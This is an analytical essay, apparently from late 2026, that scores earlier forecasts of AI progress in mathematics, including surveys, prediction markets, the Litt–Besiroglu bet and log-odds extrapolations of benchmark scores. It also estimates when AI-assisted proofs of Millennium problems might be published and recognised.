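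Tier 4 scores rose from below 10 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 early in 2026 to 88 percent for Claude Fable 5 by June, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98 percent. Some of the increase came from repairing the benchmark. Digital Applied (2026), a technology company's blog, reports that a new version in June corrected 135 problems and removed 12 across FrontierMath, and that all scores rose.

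OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, so its models may have had an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of those 28 problems and 10 of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen, which is some evidence against such an advantage for that model.

Astra scored 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, while its pre-release version scored 3 percent on Bloom's conjectures. A FrontierMath problem has a known answer, so existing methods are enough to solve it. A model can also get the answer right by spotting a pattern or trusting a plausible step that it can't justify. For Bloom's conjectures, the model had to find an argument nobody knew and then write every step in Lean. We can't tell from the two scores how much each difference contributes to the gap.

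Another approach is to have people grade ordinary written proofs. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses problems that its contributors have solved but not published. In its second round, AI systems submitted 39 solutions to ten problems, and seven of the problems had at least one solution that received a passing grade. Thirty referees judged the originality, exposition and citations as well as the mathematics. This is closer to how a journal would review the work, and it can include subjects that are hard to state in Lean, but people have to grade a new set of solutions for every new system.

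## How forecasts fared, and what can be forecast now

In 1958, AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would find and prove an important new theorem within ten years (quoted in Dean and Naibo 2024, *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty*). The prediction was several decades too early. Forecasts from the 2020s mostly erred in the other direction, giving dates in the 2030s or later for results that arrived in 2026.

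A forecast's accuracy depends on its exact terms. Tao wrote a template for predictions about AI in mathematics, with blanks for the date, expense, amount of human supervision, kind of task, success rate and quality of the result. If a forecast leaves out the amount of supervision, the Riemann proof can count as either fulfilling the forecast or not, because an expert guided that work for months.

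### Surveys and forecasting sites

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked when AI, given a list of long-standing unsolved problems such as the Millennium Prize Problems, could solve one without further human input. They also asked when AI could routinely write papers good enough for today's top mathematics journals, including coming up with the theorems. According to VentureBeat, respondents gave AI even odds of solving such a problem by 2050 (within 27 years) and of writing such papers by 2045 (within 22 years).

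OpenAI's release of October 2026 meets the survey's terms for the milestone of solving an unsolved problem, since its model settled several long-standing questions, mostly from single prompts. The survey counted a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year of deciding to, so AI reached this milestone by late 2025, about 25 years before the median date. Whether AI has reached the milestone for journal papers is still debatable, because people chose the problems in that release.

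If the yearly chance had been constant, respondents who gave even odds by 2050 would have put about 7 percent on the first three years, so one early success doesn't prove that they were badly calibrated. But their answers depended on how the question was framed. For AI that outperforms people at every task, respondents asked to name a year for a given probability reached even odds at 17 years, while those asked to name a probability for a given year reached them at 34. Estimates for journal papers hardly changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, although ChatGPT came out in between.

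Forecasting sites cover narrower events. Metaculus combines its users' estimates, and Manifold users trade with play money. Both did well over short periods. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* gave a 0.8 percent chance of a solution before July. In October 2025, Manifold's *Which Millennium Prize problem will be solved in the year 2025* gave a 2 percent chance each to the Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes.

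Longer-range forecasts varied widely. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) stood at 38 percent in November 2025. In related questions, Metaculus users expected the next Millennium Prize Problem to be solved in September 2031 and the Riemann hypothesis in December 2059. Yet Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* had stood at 58 percent in January 2025. Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* was at 31 percent in July 2025.

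| Event | Date of forecast | Forecast | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a Millennium problem before July 2025 | January 2025 | 0.8% | did not happen |
| AI helps to solve the Riemann hypothesis in 2025 | October 2025 | 2% | did not happen |
| someone solves another Millennium problem before 2028 | January 2025 | 58% | two proofs, no Clay award |
| AI solves the next Millennium problem | November 2025 | 38% | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, no Clay award |
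| next solution of a Millennium problem | November 2025 | median September 2031 | proof in September 2026, no Clay award |
| solution of the Riemann hypothesis | November 2025 | median December 2059 | proof in November 2026, no Clay award |
| AI solves a Millennium problem before 2030, with journal publication | July 2025 | 31% | two proofs, no journal publication |

A common penalty for a probability forecast is the square of its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the 2026 proofs count as solutions, the penalty is (1 − 0.58)² = 0.18 for the 58 percent forecast and (1 − 0.38)² = 0.38 for the 38 percent forecast. Always answering 50 percent would give 0.25. But most of these questions depend on the same few proofs, so the table is much closer to one test of the forecasters than to seven independent tests.

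How the forecasts fared also depends on whether "solved" means that a proof exists or that the Clay Institute has recognised it. The middle half of the forecasts for the next solution ran from October 2028 to February 2036. OpenAI's proof came well before that range, but a Clay award could still fall within it.

The median date in one forecast slipped by two years. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) asks when an AI system working independently will settle a Millennium problem and have its proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. In January 2025, 14 forecasters had a median of December 2033 and put 39 percent on a date before 2030. By the time 17 people had taken part, the median was December 2035, with 26.5 percent on a date before 2030. With so few forecasters, a couple of newcomers could have caused the shift.

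Manifold's question about a solution before 2030 has similar terms and doesn't allow people to add any mathematical insight. A judge would therefore have to decide how much of the Riemann proof came from Levent Alpöge, who credits its decisive idea to Claude. The rules also allow a solution that the Clay Institute has accepted as a submission, but the institute takes no submissions, so a solution can qualify only through a journal. A related Manifold question, *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, had a central date of March 2034.

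### The Litt–Besiroglu bet

In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that AI would not be able to write papers as good as the best human ones by 2030. Litt offered odds of 3 to 1, at which he would break even if AI had a 25 percent chance of succeeding, so he presumably thought the chance was lower.

Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, gives more exact terms. In March 2030, the best models must be able to produce number theory papers of the standard the *Annals of Mathematics* published in 2025, without detailed mathematical guidance and for at most $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt, the judge, expected to require a repeatable ability, but added that an autonomous proof of the Riemann hypothesis before 2030 should also count.

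His publicly stated view changed quickly. Willison (2025) quotes him in July 2025 as saying that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. Such a proof arrived 16 months later. Early in 2026 he told Epoch AI that the open problems AI had solved by then were about as hard as an easy or middling olympiad problem. By February he expected to lose the bet, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). In April the Manifold market gave Besiroglu a 63 percent chance of winning.

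Alpöge's proof doesn't settle the bet, because he guided the work. OpenAI's result on Landau–Siegel zeros comes closer, since it is an important theorem in number theory and most results in that release needed only one prompt. But OpenAI hasn't published the cost. Besiroglu now looks very likely to win, with more than three years left for models to improve and costs to fall.

### Predictions from people who work on formal proof

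In 2014 Josef Urban, who has worked on automated reasoning for decades, forecast usable autoformalisation for 2039. In January 2026 his paper *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (Urban, 2026) described how an AI agent had formalised most of a topology textbook for about $100 in subscription costs. He used an obscure proof assistant, Megalodon, and mostly gave the agent the same short prompt repeatedly. He concluded that autoformalisation "may become quite easy and ubiquitous in 2026", whichever proof assistant people used.

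The prediction that formalisation would be "easy" was right for people with access to the best models. Mitchell Taylor writes that formalising a paper was far from trivial in February 2026, but he and a collaborator had two of their papers in Lean within a month. He also mentions a colleague with no Lean experience before March who has since produced several million lines. The prediction about other proof assistants was also right. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) reports a complete Isabelle version of the same textbook, 85,472 lines written over 24 active days.

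"Ubiquitous" is harder to score, and Urban made a stronger forecast elsewhere. The Isabelle paper quotes him as saying it was "quite possible" that AI would formalise most reasonably written mathematics textbooks and papers in 2026. That has not happened, although he wasn't strictly wrong, since he said only "quite possible". Even OpenAI's October release had Lean code for fewer than half of its papers, and Hales reports that a project to translate all known mathematics into formal code started only in September.

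Kevin Buzzard's account is a useful check on expert intuition, although he gave no probabilities in advance. The unit distance proof relies on global class field theory, a difficult body of early twentieth-century number theory. In 2025 Buzzard helped run a summer school on formalising that theory, and the global part still "seemed like a fantasy". Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* describes how he learned on 26 May 2026 that an AI system had formalised the unit distance proof, assuming the deep theorem from class field theory. A month later, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a version without that assumption, which a model had written in three weeks. In his November introduction to Taylor's post, Buzzard wrote that he would not have believed it in 2024.

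Other predictions are too vague to score. In *Notes on a Path to AI Assistance in Mathematical Reasoning*, Kontorovich (2023) imagined that AI might give a "million-line, dense, incomprehensible proof" of the Riemann hypothesis. This describes what arrived well, but he gave no date and offered it as one possibility alongside a beautiful and comprehensible proof. Fortune (2026) reports that Christian Szegedy of Google warned of a "supermathematician" about five years earlier, but its account gives no date or test for the prediction.

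The closest guess comes from a weak source, a page of personal notes from May 2025 or earlier titled *An AI human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem*. In a rough transcript on that page, a speaker guesses 2026 for Navier–Stokes and 2029 for the Riemann hypothesis. If enough people guess, somebody will be nearly right, so this is not much evidence of skill.

Forecasters had also underestimated AI at olympiad problems. In November 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a 4 percent chance that an AI system would be able to solve the hardest problem of an International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, according to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved the hardest problem of the 2024 olympiad, although it took longer than contestants are allowed.

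### Fitting a line to benchmark scores

Benchmark scores offer a way to forecast without relying on anyone's intuition. They tend to follow an S-shaped curve over time, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach 100 percent. The usual method straightens this curve by using log-odds. If p is the score as a fraction, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the forecaster fits the line

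log(p/(1 − p)) = a + bt

where t is time and log is the natural logarithm. A score of 75 percent, for example, means odds of 3 to 1 and log-odds of 1.10. To find the date for a target score, one puts its log-odds on the left and solves for t.

Mizar is a proof assistant with a library of about 58,000 theorems. Urban's systems could prove about 14 percent of the theorems automatically in 2003 and about 40 percent in 2014. Urban reports 75 percent by July 2021.

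| Year | t (years since 2003) | Share proved | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 0 | 14% | −1.82 |
| 2014 | 11 | 40% | −0.41 |
| 2021 | 18 | 75% | 1.10 |

The least-squares line through these points has a = −1.91 and b = 0.159. A score of 90 percent has log-odds of 2.20, which the line reaches at t = (2.20 + 1.91)/0.159 ≈ 25.8, or around the start of 2029.

This date is much less precise than it looks. Some problems may be impossible for the system, perhaps because their statements are faulty. If the highest possible score is therefore c instead of 100 percent, the left side of the formula becomes log(p/(c − p)). The prover also had more time per theorem in the 2021 test than in earlier tests. One version with a ten-second limit proved only about 44 percent.

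| Change to the calculation | Year the line reaches 90% |
|---|---|
| none | 2029 |
| leave out 2003 | 2026 |
| leave out 2014 | 2028 |
| leave out 2021 | 2034 |
| set the ceiling at 95% | 2031 |
| set the ceiling at 90% | never |
| use 44% instead of 75% for 2021 | 2046 |

The Mizar series also allows a small test of the method. A line through the 2003 and 2014 points would have put 75 percent in about 2026, five years too late. Extra computing time probably explains part of that error. One test can't show how reliable the method is in general, but a five-year error in predicting something seven years away is not encouraging.

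A line fitted to AI's top scores in two 2026 rounds of First Proof could have been badly misleading. In the first round, OpenAI's model apparently solved five of the ten problems and Google DeepMind's six, though experts disagreed about one of the six, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the best model in the June round again scored six out of ten. The line would have been flat and predicted no improvement, yet three months after the June round OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. The two rounds used different problems and marking, so the equal scores don't mean that AI had stopped improving.

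### Why the scores gave so little warning

A benchmark score is an average over many problems, while a famous conjecture is a single, very hard problem. To see why this matters, suppose that a system's log-odds of solving a problem equal its ability minus the problem's difficulty. Let every benchmark problem have difficulty 0 and the conjecture, for illustration, have difficulty 10.

| Ability | Benchmark score | Chance of solving the conjecture |
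|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.005% |
| 4.6 | 99% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 50% |

Most of the progress that matters for the conjecture comes after the benchmark has stopped registering it.

A forecast extrapolated from PutnamBench scores depends on how difficult the conjecture is assumed to be. The best score on PutnamBench rose from 1 of 640 problems in July 2024 to 668 of 672 in January 2026, an increase of 11.6 in log-odds over 18 months. Continuing at that rate would give even odds on a conjecture of difficulty 10 in about September 2026, difficulty 15 in spring 2027, and difficulty 20 at the end of 2027. It is a coincidence that the first date matches the Navier–Stokes result, which arrived in September 2026, because I chose 10 arbitrarily and nobody knows how to measure a conjecture's difficulty before someone solves it.

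Differences in spending also make progress harder to judge. On that January leaderboard, one system solved 500 problems with a limit of $100 per problem and 668 with a limit of $1,400. In log-odds, that gain is as large as six months of progress at the PutnamBench rate. OpenAI ran 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes question, which takes a far larger budget than anyone uses for benchmarks.

Outsiders also saw only released models. Earlier in 2026, Thang Luong of Google told Nature that current models could write proofs of three or four pages at most. He said Google's internal models did better and might soon reach ten pages, but could not reach a hundred. In October, OpenAI published a 199-page paper on the zeros of the zeta function, from a model it had not released. In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that no single AI result was yet a world-beating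 breakthrough. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture.

That result did prompt at least one good forecast. A contributor to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) predicted that progress would not level off soon, and that AI would soon solve many problems that people could not dismiss as easier than expected. This one surprising theorem apparently predicted the rest of the year better than the First Proof scores did.

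Benchmarks also don't show which open problems could soon be solved, though specialists sometimes know. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago suggested the Jacobian conjecture to Alpöge, according to Fortune, and Alpöge then found the counterexample with Fable. For Navier–Stokes, mathematicians had been developing a strategy for years, but they expected slower progress. Before September, Scientific American wrote that one team might need years to prove that its suspected blow-up for the related Euler equations was real. By 20 November, Alpöge and two colleagues had proved an Euler blow-up with heavy AI assistance.

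### Single prompts and months of guidance

OpenAI's October results and Alpöge's proof can be roughly compared. OpenAI's model, which produced most of its results from single prompts, showed that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. After months of guided work, Alpöge and Claude lowered that bound to 1/2, which is the full Riemann hypothesis.

Expert guidance may explain the difference, but Alpöge also used a different model and probably a different amount of computing. His timeline starts on the day OpenAI published its results, so he may also have learned from them. Separating these causes would require testing the same model with the same amount of computing, with and without an expert. Nobody has published such an experiment for a problem of this size.

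### Which theorems may come next

Four Millennium problems still lack a full solution: the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture about cubic equations, the mass gap in Yang–Mills theory, and P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

The recent rate of success gives little information about when these problems will be solved. AI systems helped to prove two Millennium problems in 2026. If such results arrive at random at a steady rate, the 90 percent confidence interval for that rate is 0.36 to 6.3 a year. The chance of at least one more in the next year could be anywhere from 30 percent to more than 99 percent. The rate probably isn't steady, since models are improving but the remaining problems may be harder.

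Less famous results provide a larger sample. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists 717 records of open problems that authors reported solving with AI. Of the 329 records with a known problem date, 92 concern problems from before 2000 and 36 concern problems from 2026. The total counts reported solutions rather than confirmed theorems, because an AI system assigned the labels from the authors' own descriptions and nobody independently checked the solutions. The records support a forecast that AI will keep solving old problems in large numbers, but not a forecast of when it will solve any particular one.

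Forecasts could instead consider whether mathematicians already have a promising approach. In September, commenters on *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow's blog Computational Complexity, argued that AI had succeeded because people had already found a path to explore, and that P versus NP had no such path. Fortnow thought a proof of P versus NP would "have to be surprising because the usual tools won't work". The Riemann hypothesis soon weakened this argument. Andrew Granville told Quanta Magazine that many number theorists of his generation had found it too daunting even to attempt. The lack of a human approach is therefore only a weak reason to expect a longer wait.

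For proofs without expert guidance, a useful forecast would name the problem, prompt, budget and number of attempts in advance. The open problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* make this easier because Epoch grades each one by importance. It rates finding a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular group of symmetries as a major advance, and finding an algorithm that recognises knots that a single crossing change can untie as a breakthrough. A forecaster can then give a probability for each grade instead of one date for "AI mathematics".

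*Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* argues that developers can train models on mathematics with automatic feedback, which is harder in most other kinds of work. This is a general reason to expect such proofs to keep getting better, though the essay describes a temporary slowdown as possible but not the outcome to bet on. Proof checkers help with this training because they can confirm solutions that no human could have produced. They can't judge whether a new definition or question is worth studying, so the argument applies better to proving given statements than to the rest of research.

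### When people may accept the results

Past cases show how long publication and recognition can take. In the table, the dates for Perelman come from Scientific American, and the announcement date for Hales comes from Urban, in *AI4REASON*.

| Proof | Announcement | Journal publication | Later prize | Years from announcement to prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiles, Fermat's Last Theorem | 1993 | 1995 | Wolfskehl Prize, 1997 | 4 |
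| Perelman, Poincaré conjecture | 2002–03 | none by Perelman | Clay Millennium Prize, 2010 | 7–8 |
| Hales, Kepler conjecture | 1998 | 2005 | Fulkerson Prize, 2009 | 11 |

These three cases are a weak guide to the Riemann proof. They are famous successes, and their delays had different causes. Wiles had to repair a serious gap, Perelman's readers had to fill in details, and Hales's referees could not check all the computer calculations. Machine checks have already removed most of this kind of doubt about the Riemann proof's correctness. But Wiles, Perelman and Hales could all explain their arguments, while Alpöge has not mastered large parts of his.

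AI may also shorten the time it takes to explain a proof. Mathematicians simplified OpenAI's proof about Landau–Siegel zeros within a month, though they had a written paper to start from. Explaining the Riemann proof so that specialists can follow it therefore seems more likely to take a year or two than a decade. This judgement rests on very few cases and assumes that enough experts want to do the work. In a Washington Post story that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) republished in August, Litt saw a chance of human expertise in mathematics being "totally lost". If that happened, nobody would be left to accept a proof in the usual sense.

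The earliest date for a Clay award is easier to calculate. The rules require two years between publication and an award, and no journal had published the Riemann proof by 5 December 2026. The institute therefore can't award the prize before December 2028 unless it changes its rules. Later publication moves the date by the same amount:

| Assumed publication | Earliest award |
|---|---|
| June 2027 | June 2029 |
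| November 2028, after a wait like Wiles's | November 2030 |
| November 2033, after a wait like Hales's | November 2035 |

The institute also has to determine that the proof is generally accepted and evaluate the solution, so the award would probably come later. For an award before 2030, a journal would have to publish the proof before the end of 2027.

Forecasts about publication can depend on editors' decisions as much as on AI's abilities. In January 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will a computer program be listed as an author* was that a program would appear as an author in the *Annals of Mathematics* in May 2030. AI can already prove theorems of that standard, but the usual authorship policies would still require the journal to put a person's name on the paper.
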